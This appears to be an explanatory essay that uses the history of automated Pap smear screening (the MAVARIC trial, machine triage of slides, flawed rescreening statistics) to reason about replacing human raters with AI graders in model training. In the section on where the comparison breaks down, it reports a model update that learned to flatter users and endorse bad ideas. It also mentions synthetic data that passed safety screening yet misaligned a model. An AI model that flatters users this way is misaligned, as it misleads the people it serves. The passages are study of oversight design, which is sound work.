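# Keeping human raters skilled as machines take over annotation: the evidence from automated Pap smear screening

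## How Pap smears are read and what human raters do for AI labs

The Pap smear is a test for early signs of cancer in the cervix, the neck of the womb. A doctor or nurse collects cells, a laboratory stains them on a glass slide, and a trained person searches the slide under a microscope for cells that may be turning cancerous. Surgeons can remove such cells in a simple operation, so a correct reading can prevent the cancer. In *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*, Bengtsson and Malm (2014) cite as evidence the fall in Swedish cases from 20 per 100,000 women in 1965 to 6.6 in 2005.

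From the 1990s on, laboratories used machines to do part of the work of reading Pap smears, and later they began running a virus test first. People still read smears, but they did less of the reading, and what they looked at changed. AI companies are now making a similar change. They used to rely on raters, people who label data or judge model outputs, for most of the judgements that shape a model. Models now make many of those judgements, and a smaller group of people checks the results.

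### Searching a slide

In the original method, the doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix with a brush or spatula and smears them straight onto a slide of about 25 by 50 millimetres. In the newer liquid-based method, they put the cells into a vial of preservative, and laboratory equipment then spreads the cells on a slide in a thin, even layer. Either way, the laboratory applies the Papanicolaou stain, which makes it easier to tell abnormal cells from normal ones.

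In an abnormal cell, the nucleus grows and loses its regular outline, its chromatin (the packed DNA) turns coarse and uneven, and the material around the nucleus shrinks. These changes are easy to describe but harder to find. By Bengtsson and Malm's figures, a conventional smear holds a few hundred thousand cells, and a nucleus is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The screener, who reads the smear first (and is called a cytotechnologist in the United States), looks through about 1,000 fields of view at low magnification and switches to a stronger lens when something looks suspicious. This takes five to ten minutes on average. At 70 slides in a seven-hour day, which Bengtsson and Malm give as a recommended ceiling, the screener covers nearly three fields every second.

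Liquid-based slides hold fewer cells, between 5,000 and 50,000 according to a doctor quoted by Yale Medicine. The abnormal slides that screeners miss mostly contain few abnormal cells. The 2022 review *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* describes an analysis in which 34 of 43 missed smears (79%) held fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of the 45 smears (11%) that readers had correctly flagged.

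### What the grades mean and who assigns them

Laboratories report Pap smear results using the Bethesda System, a standard vocabulary that dates from 1988. Most smears are negative. Abnormalities in the flat cells that line the outer cervix are given one of four grades, and there are separate categories for gland cells and for cancer. Sozen, Sahin and colleagues (2026) compared these four grades with biopsies from 904 women at an Istanbul hospital in *Cytology–Biopsy Concordance in High-Risk Human Papillomavirus–Positive Women with Abnormal Cytology Findings*. The last column of the table below gives the share of women in each grade whose biopsy showed a high-grade lesion, meaning one likely to need treatment.

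| Grade | What the reader saw | High-grade lesion on biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | Changes beyond ordinary irritation, but too slight for a firm grade | about 11% |
| LSIL | Mild changes, mostly from a passing viral infection | 27% |
| ASC-H | Worrying cells, but not enough for a definite high-grade reading | 63% |
| HSIL | Marked changes in the nucleus: the high-grade abnormality | 86% |

These women had all tested positive for the virus that causes cervical cancer, so the percentages would be lower in the general population. The order matters here because each step up the scale means a higher risk and can change the woman's care. A low-grade result may only bring her next smear forward. A high-grade result typically leads to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, and to an operation if the doctor confirms the lesion.

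Two professions share the reading. Screeners train for about a year and see every slide. Pathologists are doctors, and they mostly see what the screeners pass up to them. Under the US cytology rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a pathologist must confirm every smear that a screener reads as abnormal, along with those that show merely reactive or healing changes. A smear that the screener passes as normal needs no such signature, although the laboratory must re-read a sample of them. Most US smears therefore have only one reader, as CMS's *Proposals to Improve Cytology Proficiency Testing* (2009) points out. (CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that administers the laboratory rules.)

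A doctor will look at a screener's false alarms within days, but probably nobody will look again at a slide on which the screener missed something unless the woman falls ill. Much of the regulation of smear laboratories is meant to make up for this lack of review.

### The 1987 articles and the law that followed

That regulation began with a series of articles in *The Wall Street Journal* in November and December 1987, in which Walt Bogdanich reported that American laboratories were missing cervical cancers through carelessness. CMS's *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009), a later proposal to revise the rules, lists the causes the articles gave: too much work per screener, missing quality control and poorly educated staff. The series won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988.

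Both houses of Congress held hearings that spring. Witnesses described overworked, unqualified personnel and inaccurate results that could prove fatal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). In October Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, known as CLIA. According to CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), the law extended federal oversight to virtually every US laboratory that tests human specimens for medical purposes, not only those that read smears. The final detailed rules appeared more than three years later, on 28 February 1992.

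Congress required each person who reads Pap smears to be tested. In other specialties, an outside programme sends the laboratory specimens of known composition and grades the laboratory on its answers. CMS says smear readers are tested individually because the work takes intense concentration and slides rarely get a second reader. The rules also limit how many slides a person may read in a day and require laboratories to look for their own errors. Because of these requirements, smear reading has left a detailed record of human error.

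### Machines, then a virus test

Engineers began trying to automate the search for abnormal cells in the 1950s. One early American device failed because it flagged every sample as suspicious. Working products reached laboratories in the 1990s and 2000s, and *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011) sorts them into two designs. In one, the machine clears some slides as negative without human review. In the other, it picks out the most suspicious fields on each slide for a screener to examine.

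The bigger change came from testing for human papillomavirus (HPV), a common virus with more than 200 types. Persistent HPV infection causes about 99.7% of cervical cancers, and a laboratory can detect the high-risk types from their DNA without anyone looking at a cell. In *Cervical Cancer Prevention in the Digital Era*, Balachandra, Emery and Liu describe how doctors first used the HPV test to follow up unclear smears, then used it alongside the smear, and now increasingly use it as the first test, giving smears only to women who test positive.

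England made that last move in 2019. Saeed-Chesterman (2025), writing for the Royal College of Pathologists, cites an estimate that the change cut the smear workload by about 70%. She says the reader's role has shifted from screening to "targeted interpretation". The United States has gone less far. In its *Update to the Women's Preventive Services Guidelines* (2026), the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) prefers an HPV test every five years for women aged 30 to 65 but still accepts an HPV test and a smear together. For women aged 21 to 29, it still recommends a smear alone every three years. Balachandra and colleagues note that two major American medical bodies would start HPV testing at 25.

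Screeners in England today therefore read samples that another test has already filtered, so they see fewer slides, and a larger share of those slides are abnormal. People who check AI outputs are in much the same position when software decides which items reach them.

### What raters do

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. A rater might write a good answer from scratch, which the model then learns to imitate, or read two answers from the model and choose the better one. A third task uses a rubric, a checklist that might give points for stating a time limit, mentioning that reheating may not help, and avoiding needless alarm. The fourth task is checking safety labels. A filter has already tagged a request as, say, harmless or related to self-harm, and the rater decides whether the tag is right.

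OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, in which about 40 contractors wrote answers and ranked outputs, set the pattern for the first two tasks. Rubrics have since become far more prominent, and the raters who write them are often specialists. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. GPT-4.1, rather than the physicians, then marked the models' answers against these criteria, and OpenAI compared part of its marking with physicians' judgements.

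### How a comparison becomes a training signal

In the rice question from earlier, answer A says to throw the rice away because reheating may not destroy the toxins that bacteria have left in it. Answer B says the rice will be fine if it is heated through. The rater picks A.

That choice trains a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to give answers a score. Write the two scores as $r_A$ and $r_B$. A standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, turns them into the probability that a rater would prefer A:

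$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5, the formula gives A a probability of only 0.43, even though the rater chose A. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to one minus the probability of the chosen answer, here 0.57. After many such comparisons, A might score 1.5 points above B, giving it a probability of 0.82. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores those answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. One rater's choice therefore affects answers to questions the rater never saw.

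The same arithmetic applies if a tired rater mistakenly picks B at this later stage. The reward model gave B a probability of only 0.18, so the size of the correction is 0.82, more than four times what it would be for another correct label. Other labels may outweigh the mistake, but the formula doesn't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

An AI grader replaces the rater at this step. It receives the question, the two answers and a written principle, such as "prefer the answer that is safer for the reader", and chooses one of the answers. The later steps stay the same. Anthropic used this method in 2022 for judgements about harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

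Synthetic data replaces human raters' writing as well as their judging. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 600,000 worked solutions written by an earlier version of the model as training examples, after discarding the wrong ones. For some of them, it used another of its models to check whether the answer matched the known solution. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses. Claude was therefore doing much of the work raters used to do in applying principles that people wrote.

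### Where the comparison breaks down

A smear reading is a prediction about tissue that a biopsy can check. In the Istanbul study by Sozen and colleagues, the smear and the biopsy agreed in only 50.7% of cases. The study included only women whose smears were already abnormal, though, and in ordinary practice a woman with a normal result seldom has a biopsy. If her result was wrong, the error usually comes to light only if she develops cancer years later, and even then the screener may not be at fault. In several of the studies in *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, a second look found abnormal cells on just over half of the false-negative slides. In other studies, the share was 15% or less. On the remaining slides, the brush may never have picked up the abnormal cells.

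Some of what AI raters judge has a check at least as good as a biopsy. A program passes its tests or it doesn't, and a sum has an answer. But no later event settles whether a reply was too blunt, or whether a borderline request deserved a refusal. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and there was no tissue to send for when they differed. Any miss rate for labels like these is really a rate of disagreement with some other judge, so an AI lab that borrows the smear laboratories' statistics has to decide first who that judge is. (This is an inference from the comparison; the smear laboratories never had to face the problem in this form.)

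Unlike cells, a model in training also changes in response to the people judging it, because it learns to produce whatever they approve. Screeners may overlook a certain kind of small, pale abnormal cell for twenty years without making it any more common. The mix of slides does change, and Saeed-Chesterman notes that vaccination is making high-grade abnormalities rarer. But it doesn't shift towards whatever screeners are worst at seeing, as a model's output can shift towards the errors its raters miss. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had begun to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Those were ordinary users, but a hired rater with a weakness for confident prose would have the same effect. An error rate measured on one version of a model may therefore be too low for the next, even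 if the raters are as careful as before, though this is again an inference.

The right answer for a smear can change when the grading scale does. The Bethesda categories have had two main updates since 1988, in 2001 and 2014. Nayar and Kurtycz (2015) report that the 2014 update made minimal changes to the terms, and that the editors turned down proposals for a grade between LSIL and HSIL. Changing a scale makes old records harder to compare with new ones, even when the new scale is better. Poland used to sort smears into five Papanicolaou classes, which do not map one-to-one onto the Bethesda grades, so *Cervical Cytological Abnormalities in Women with Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2026) uses approximate conversions for old records.

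Guidelines for rating AI output change much faster than the criteria for reading Pap smears. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and said it intended to use the document to guide the people who label data. It revised the document several times in 2025. A slide with a confirmed high-grade abnormality can serve as a test item for as long as the stain lasts, but a chatbot reply that raters correctly marked as faulty in January may be acceptable under the guidelines in June. A lab that keeps a bank of items with known answers would therefore probably have to re-check them each time the guidelines change.

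## Deciding what the machine reads and what people read

Laboratories that bought reading machines had to decide how much of each slide a person would still look at. Some kept a full human reading and added the machine as a check. Others used the machine to narrow down what people saw, and one product allowed laboratories to file some slides without anyone looking at them.

### Four ways to divide the work

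In the oldest design, a person reads every slide and the machine then checks the ones that person passed as normal. Two American products worked this way in the mid-1990s. PAPNET used a neural network to pick 128 images of suspicious-looking cells from each slide. A screener looked through them on a monitor and put the slide back under the microscope if anything seemed wrong. The AutoPap 300 QC gave each slide a score, and the laboratory rescreened the high-scoring slides rather than a random sample. Because a person had already read every slide in full, a poor machine could waste time but was unlikely to cause many new misses. This design also saved no labour on the first reading. Neither product was still on sale when *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reported the large English trial described below.

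The AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, scans each slide and ranks it by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. It labels the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of the total, "No Further Review", and the laboratory may report them as negative without anyone looking at them. The machine sorts the rest into five groups of roughly equal size.

In a third design, a person checks every slide but at first sees only part of it. The ThinPrep Imaging System selects 22 fields of view, and a motorised microscope shows the screener each one in turn. FocalPoint GS, the version of FocalPoint with a guided microscope, does the same with 10 fields. The screener passes the slide if all the fields look normal, and reads the whole slide if any looks suspicious.

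With the newest design, screeners read most slides without a microscope. Hologic's Genius system, which US regulators cleared in 2024, photographs each slide at several depths of focus and merges the pictures into one sharp image. An algorithm then analyses every cell and shows the screener a gallery of the most relevant ones on a monitor.

*Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) compared the gallery with the 22-field microscope on 1,500 consecutive cases at a Dallas laboratory. Average review time, including any pathologist time, fell from 138 seconds to 70. Two of the eight authors work for Hologic, which makes both systems.

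### The MAVARIC trial

Most early studies of the field-picking machines were favourable. Kitchener and colleagues list these studies and their weaknesses. Some compared one period with the next, some compared two different slides from the same woman, and many counted abnormal readings without checking them against biopsies. MAVARIC was meant to avoid all three problems.

Between 2006 and 2009 the trial included samples from 72,837 women in Greater Manchester, all read at one laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned about two thirds of the slides (48,271) to be read twice, first with a machine's help and then manually. The remaining slides were read only manually. All the slides went through the same workflow, and the first screener left no marks on the glass, so manual screeners couldn't tell whether a slide had already been through the machine. If the two readings differed, the woman's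 care was based on the more severe result. Women with high-grade readings went for colposcopy, as did those with low-grade readings and a positive HPV test.

The main outcome was how many high-grade lesions, confirmed by biopsy, each kind of reading had caught. Both caught 577. Manual reading alone caught another 83 and assisted reading alone another 31. The ratio of the two totals is the relative sensitivity:

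$$\frac{577 + 31}{577 + 83} = \frac{608}{660} \approx 0.92$$

Assisted reading was therefore about 8% less sensitive than manual reading, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 11%. The trial could measure only relative sensitivity, because women whose slides passed both readings did not normally have a biopsy, so nobody knows how many lesions they had. Kitchener and colleagues took from earlier work an estimate that manual reading catches 79% of abnormal slides. If that is right, the gap is 6.3 percentage points. They had decided in advance to accept only a gap of less than 5 points.

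Assisted reading produced slightly fewer false alarms. It correctly classed 97.3% of women without a high-grade lesion as negative, compared with 96.8% for manual reading. The researchers estimated that manual reading would have sent 250 more women to colposcopy and found 47 more lesions among them, a trade-off they considered worthwhile.

Reviewers re-examined 61 of the slides with lesions that only manual reading had caught. In 46 of them, about three quarters, the abnormal cells were in the fields that the screener had been shown, so those misses were human errors. The machine had failed to present the abnormal cells in the other 15, six of which FocalPoint had marked for no further review.

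The reviewers also looked for reasons the screeners had missed these cells. Some slides held very few cells, and some had dark, crowded clumps that are hard to interpret. In about 18% of the cases they examined, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field. When a screener moves a slide by hand, the fields overlap, so a cell at the edge of one is nearer the middle of the next. The machine's fields don't overlap. The reviewers also thought screeners found doubtful cells harder to judge without the rest of the slide for context. The disagreements were spread evenly over the three years, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain them.

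Boredom may have contributed to the misses. All five screeners who did the assisted reading strongly agreed that it was more monotonous than manual reading, and four said they concentrated better when reading manually. Five people are too few to show that monotony caused the misses. One screener asked for training that would reveal mistakes as they happened, but the trial protocol did not allow screeners to see where the two readings had disagreed.

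Screeners read 66 to 75 slides a day with the machines and about 40 without, an increase of 60 to 80%. But the cost of each high-grade lesion found was almost the same, £2,892 with assistance and £2,838 without, because the equipment was expensive and assisted reading found fewer lesions. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading.

A Scottish evaluation reached a different conclusion. It assigned about 110,000 samples to either manual reading or the ThinPrep system and found similar shares of high-grade readings, 1.38% and 1.45%. But no slide was read both ways, and the evaluation counted readings rather than biopsy results, so it could easily have missed a gap of the size MAVARIC found. MAVARIC's main weakness is that it took place in a single laboratory.

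### Slides that nobody reads

MAVARIC's result for "No Further Review" was much better. People still read these slides during the trial, which showed what the laboratory would have missed by filing them unread. The table gives the figures for routine screening samples, from the machine's lowest-ranked slides to its highest.

| FocalPoint's ranking | Slides | High-grade lesions | Lesions per 1,000 slides |
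|---|---|---|---|
| No Further Review | 3,740 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Group 5 (least suspicious) | 2,910 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Group 4 | 2,745 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Group 3 | 2,717 | 20 | 7.4 |
| Group 2 | 2,708 | 27 | 10.0 |
| Group 1 (most suspicious) | 2,411 | 152 | 63.0 |

Filing the bottom group unread would have saved 22% of the reading and missed 2 of the 222 known lesions, or 0.9%. Filing group 5 as well would have raised the saving to 39% and the share of lesions missed to 5%. Adding group 4 would have raised them to 55% and 10%. No cutoff in the ranking is safe in itself, so the laboratory has to decide how many missed lesions it will accept for each hour of reading it saves.

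These percentages are probably too low. The table includes only lesions that were biopsied, usually because of an abnormal reading, so it leaves out any that the human readers also missed. The researchers also failed to retrieve about a tenth of the FocalPoint slides from storage. Even so, FocalPoint did well when it worked alone on the easiest slides, while most of the problems arose when a person had to interpret a handful of fields that a machine had chosen.

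The result also depended on which women the slides came from. Some of the trial's samples were not routine, such as those from colposcopy clinics or from women having repeat tests. FocalPoint marked 829 of these for no further review, and eight of the women had high-grade lesions. That is 9.7 per 1,000, about 18 times the rate among routine samples with the same label. These figures support the US regulator's recommendation, reported by Kitchener and colleagues, to use the label only for routine slides.

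### When the machine alone scores higher

The machines in MAVARIC used older image analysis. In 2026 Xue and colleagues reported much more favourable results from a randomised crossover trial of a deep learning system in 1,920 women at four Chinese centres. Four junior readers with one to three years' experience read every slide twice, once with the system and once by ordinary microscopy, in random order and at least four weeks apart.

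With the system's help, the readers' sensitivity rose from 71.3% to 85.7%. Their specificity, the share of normal slides they correctly passed, barely changed (85.1% and 86.5%). Median reading time fell from about three minutes to half a minute. But the system alone had a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 84.0%, according to ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), a summary on a medical news site.

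Taken at face value, these figures mean that the junior readers reduced the machine's sensitivity. Suppose 100 slides in every 1,000 are abnormal. The machine alone would catch about 92 of them and raise 144 false alarms. A junior reader using the machine would catch about 86 and raise around 122, dismissing 22 false alarms but also six real abnormalities. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on how serious those six are. The machine alone missed no high-grade abnormalities in this trial, so a laboratory would want to know whether its readers were overruling the machine on any.

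Experienced readers seem to add more. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) compared another system with senior cytopathologists in community screening. Sensitivity was about the same (87.8% for the machine, 85.4% for the doctors), but the doctors' specificity was higher, at 90.1% against the machine's 83.1%. In the same hypothetical 1,000 slides, the doctors would raise about 89 false alarms and the machine about 152. So these doctors mainly added the ability to recognise that a worrying cell was harmless. If that holds more widely, a laboratory that keeps only a few people should keep its most skilled ones, because rejecting a machine's false alarms takes more judgement than finding obvious abnormalities.

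A person may also help with cases that hardly affect the average score. For instance, Xue and colleagues' sample included few abnormal gland cells, so the machine's 91.8% is weak evidence about how well it would find them.

The 2026 trial's results are not enough to overturn MAVARIC's. The software is far better, but the comparison was also easier. MAVARIC compared assisted reading with the routine work of an established screening laboratory, whereas the 2026 trial compared it with the work of beginners who missed more than a quarter of abnormal slides. The readers also knew when they were using the system and that researchers were studying them, and either could have affected how carefully they worked. The two trials also defined a correct answer differently.

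### Who decides what the right answer is

MAVARIC checked readings against biopsy results, while the 2026 trial checked them against the judgment of two senior cytopathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. The advantage of expert consensus is that it supplies an answer for every slide, including those that all the readers called negative. The 2026 trial could therefore report sensitivity itself, while MAVARIC could report only a ratio of sensitivities.

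The drawback of scoring against expert consensus is that nobody can score better than the experts. Suppose 110 slides come from women with disease, and the experts recognise 100 of them. A machine that flags all 110 is marked down for ten false alarms, while a machine that misses the same ten slides as the experts gets a perfect score. A machine is quite likely to repeat the experts' mistakes if developers trained it on labels from similar experts. A high score therefore shows that a machine reads slides as senior doctors do, but it can't show which of them is right where they differ.

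Murphy and colleagues' comparison in Dallas had the same problem. They treated the laboratory's original reports as correct, and the laboratory usually relied on the 22-field microscope. Readers using the Genius gallery called 10.0% of cases abnormal, compared with 6.3% on the microscope, and agreed less often with the original negative reports (92.0% against 96.1%). Murphy and colleagues suggest that the extra abnormal calls may be false alarms by people new to the system, but some may be abnormalities that the original readers missed. Telling the two apart would require biopsies or follow-up.

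AI labs usually judge an AI grader by how often it agrees with a majority of raters, so they face this problem on nearly every task. Where a harder check exists, such as running the code or looking up the source, it seems worth paying for on at least the items where the grader and the raters disagree. (This is an inference from the smear trials.)

### Trying the machine on one's own staff

Most of the misses in MAVARIC came from how people interpreted what they were shown, so a laboratory can't learn from a manufacturer's study how its own screeners will do and has to test them itself. For example, if a laboratory with 17 screeners adopted an imager and had each of them manually reread 200 slides that came out negative in machine-assisted reading, they would reread 3,400 slides in all.

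Such a check is better at finding problems with the whole system than with one person. In the Dallas study, four of the 1,500 cases, or about 0.27%, were high-grade. If high-grade slides were that common and a screener missed a quarter of them, 200 negatives would contain only 0.13 missed high-grade slides on average, so the check would find none for most screeners that careless. Across all 3,400 slides, the expected number is a little over two. Milder abnormalities are more common, so the check has a better chance of catching those. It also lets each screener compare the chosen fields directly with the rest of the slide, which is close to the feedback the Manchester screener had asked for.

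An AI lab could do the same whenever it introduces a new AI grader or replaces the model behind an old one. Each rater would rejudge a batch of items passed with the grader's help, this time without seeing its output. This too is an inference. If serious faults are as rare as high-grade smears, each rater's batch would need to be much larger than 200 items.

### The same designs in annotation

Each way of dividing the slides between the machine and people has a counterpart in annotation, though the lessons below are inferences, except those about Pap smears.

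PAPNET's counterpart in annotation is a model that checks labels after raters submit them and sends the doubtful ones to a second rater. This is probably the safest way to start using a new AI grader, because people still make every judgement. It also produces a record of where the grader and the raters disagree, which a lab will need before it gives the grader a larger role.

It is now more common for an AI grader to label everything while people make spot checks. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chinese screening programme for 0.7 million women that worked much like this. Cytologists examined all the slides that the machine classified as abnormal and a random selection of the others. The random selection matters most for finding the grader's misses, because raters who see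 only what it flags can correct only its false alarms.

Confidence-based routing corresponds to "No Further Review". The AI grader gives each item a label and a confidence score, and items above some threshold skip the raters. The score might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Either can be high when the model is wrong. Before choosing a threshold, a lab would therefore have to build its own version of the FocalPoint table by taking a random sample from every band of confidence, having raters judge the items without seeing the scores, and counting the faults in each band. A new model version or a change in the guidelines could shift all of those counts.

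The 829 non-routine slides are a good argument for human-only strata, meaning categories of item that go to raters however confident the grader is. A "No Further Review" label carried about 18 times the risk in that group, and an average over all slides would have hidden the difference. In annotation, likely candidates are newly written policies, languages in which the lab has barely tested the grader, and topics such as self-harm where one miss could do serious damage. Human-only strata also give the lab a continuing supply of labels that no model has influenced.

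Field-picking machines and galleries resemble tools that pull out the suspicious parts of a long document for a rater to check. An AI agent's record of a day's work may run to hundreds of pages, and nobody will read all of it. MAVARIC suggests that people miss things even when the machine chooses the right extracts, partly because they lack context. Raters should at least be able to open the full record, and they should read all of it if an extract looks suspicious, just as screeners check the whole slide if they suspect something in the 22 fields. Designers also have to decide whether raters should form a view before seeing the machine's selection.

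These arrangements all check items one at a time, so some harms can escape all of them. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that synthetic data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model trained on it.

### Testing whether a model may replace a rater

A lab first has to decide whether a model is good enough to replace a rater. The simplest test is to replace one rater with the model and see whether agreement falls. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, using six models and ten tasks, such as judging whether a code summary was accurate. They found that on some tasks, but not all, a model could do some of the human work with agreement equal or close to that between people.

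They also proposed two ways of telling when a swap is likely to work. If different models agree on a task, the task is probably suitable, and within a task, a model's confidence can help to pick out the items it may take. Agreement can mislead, though, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) offer a more formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three raters who have labelled the same items, and it asks whether the model represents the group about as well as one of its members does. The steps are:

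1. Set aside one rater, $j$. On each item, measure how well rater $j$'s label matches those of the remaining raters, and do the same for the model's label.
2. Let $\rho^{m}_j$ be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as rater $j$ does. Let $\rho^{h}_j$ be the share on which rater $j$ matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
3. Test statistically whether $\rho^{m}_j > \rho^{h}_j - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster than a person.
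4. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The recommended margin is 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because expert time is more expensive. The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose the model and rater $j$ tie on 70 of 100 items, the model does better on 12, and the rater does better on 18. Then $\rho^{m}_j$ is 0.82 and $\rho^{h}_j$ is 0.88. The gap of 0.06 is smaller than both margins, but the model succeeds only at 0.2, because 0.06 is too close to 0.1 for the test to rule out chance with so few items.

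MAVARIC also fixed its margin in advance and put the burden of proof on the machine. Its margin was much tighter, at 5 percentage points of sensitivity, and its planners wanted about 630 high-grade lesions to test it. The Alternative Annotator Test can run on as few as 50 to 100 items, which makes it practical but barely able to detect when a model misses rare faults. Suppose two of 100 chatbot replies are dangerous and all the raters spot both. A model that approves every reply misses both but still matches the raters on the other 98. Its $\rho^{m}_j$ is 0.98, against a perfect 1 for each rater, and it passes comfortably even at the stricter margin.

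A lab that wants a model to catch rare faults should therefore test it on a sample with many more of those faults than normal work contains, and count misses separately from overall agreement. The MAVARIC researchers similarly enriched their sample by adding slides from colposcopy clinics. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading in the main analysis, and 9% less sensitive when they repeated that analysis on routine slides alone.

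## Measuring how many errors get through

The MAVARIC researchers could compare two ways of reading because their laboratory read most of its slides twice. Few laboratories can do that in routine work. They usually reread a small share of the slides that screeners have passed as normal, and use the results to estimate how many abnormal slides were missed. US law requires this check, but it makes the number of missed slides seem much lower than it is. A quick reading before the full one gives a more accurate estimate.

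### The 10% rescreen

Under 42 CFR 493.1274, the cytology section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*, a laboratory must reread at least 10% of the cases its screeners called negative. It picks these cases at random from its whole caseload, but must include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced screener must reread the cases before the laboratory reports their results.

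In its guidance for inspectors, CMS (2025) adds that screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will choose. If they knew, they could take more care over those slides. Laboratories where only pathologists read smears are exempt from the 10% rescreen, but they still need a programme for finding errors, which must include comparing smear reports with biopsies.

Every year the laboratory must also count its cases, results by grade, disagreements between smear and biopsy, and negatives that a rescreen changed to LSIL or worse. It must compare each person's case reviews with the figures for the whole laboratory, record the reasons for any discrepancy, and correct the problem where appropriate.

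### Why the rescreen flatters the laboratory

Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 smears, of which 400 are abnormal. Its screeners find 340 and miss 60, so their true sensitivity is 85%. If they raise no false alarms, the 60 misses are among the 9,660 slides read as negative. A 10% rescreen covers 966 of those slides, including about 6 of the misses. A rereader who catches 30% of them will find about 1.8. The laboratory multiplies by ten, concludes that it missed 18 abnormal smears, and calculates its sensitivity as 340 out of 358, or 95%.

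The error comes from treating the rereader as perfect. If $S$ is the screeners' true sensitivity and $c$ is the share of their misses that the rereader catches, the laboratory will calculate

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{S}{S + c(1 - S)}$$

| Share of misses the rereader catches | Apparent sensitivity when the truth is 85% | Apparent sensitivity when the truth is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 70% |
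| 50% | 92% | 82% |
| 30% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 98% | 96% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A laboratory that misses 30% of abnormal smears can therefore look better than one that misses 15%, if its rescreening is poor enough. Gill (2012) wrote in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a public comment on US workload rules: "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." He added that laboratories have little incentive to rescreen well.

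The 30% in the example is realistic. *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial of the AutoPap machine. Manual rescreening missed 73% of the abnormal slides that it could have caught, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. It found only 11 cases, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Rereading would be harder because the first screener has already removed the obvious abnormalities and, in the example, only one of every 161 remaining slides is abnormal.

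According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009), most US laboratories were reporting sensitivities well above 95% from rescreening, whereas large blinded studies had consistently put the sensitivity of routine screening at about 80%.

The yearly comparison of individual screeners is even less reliable, because it rests on so few errors. At the rates in the example, a screener who reads 3,000 smears a year misses 18 abnormal ones. The 10% rescreen includes about two of these, and the rereader finds, on average, one every two years. In most years the screener's record will show no errors. A colleague who misses twice as many still has about a one in three chance of a year with no recorded errors.

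### Two rates under one name

People have also used "false negative rate" to mean both the miss rate, which is the share of women with the disease who test negative, and the share of negative results that are wrong. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* (May, 1974) reworked an earlier study of 24,103 women, of whom an estimated 225 had cervical cancer, or cancer still confined to the surface layer, despite a negative result. Those 225 were 59% of the 379 women who had the disease, but 0.95% of the 23,587 women with negative results. The original researchers had quoted rates of the second kind, which mostly reflect how rare the disease is.

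The 225 was itself projected from nine cancers that doctors found by examining tissue from 628 women with negative smears. May calculated that chance variation in just one part of the estimate could put the miss rate anywhere from 46% to 74%.

CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review of rescreening studies, found published rates from less than 1% to 93%. Some researchers had calculated the wrong fraction. Others had reread only smears from high-risk women or from women who later developed disease. Researchers also disagreed about whether a slide with slight, doubtful changes counted as a miss. CDC advised basing the rate on a random sample, which removes bias in the choice of slides but can't correct for abnormalities that people overlook on rereading.

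### The rapid prescreen

In a rapid prescreen, a second person looks briefly at every slide before the full reading and notes whether it needs review. The full reader then examines the slide without knowing what the prescreener thought. If either suspects an abnormality, a pathologist decides.

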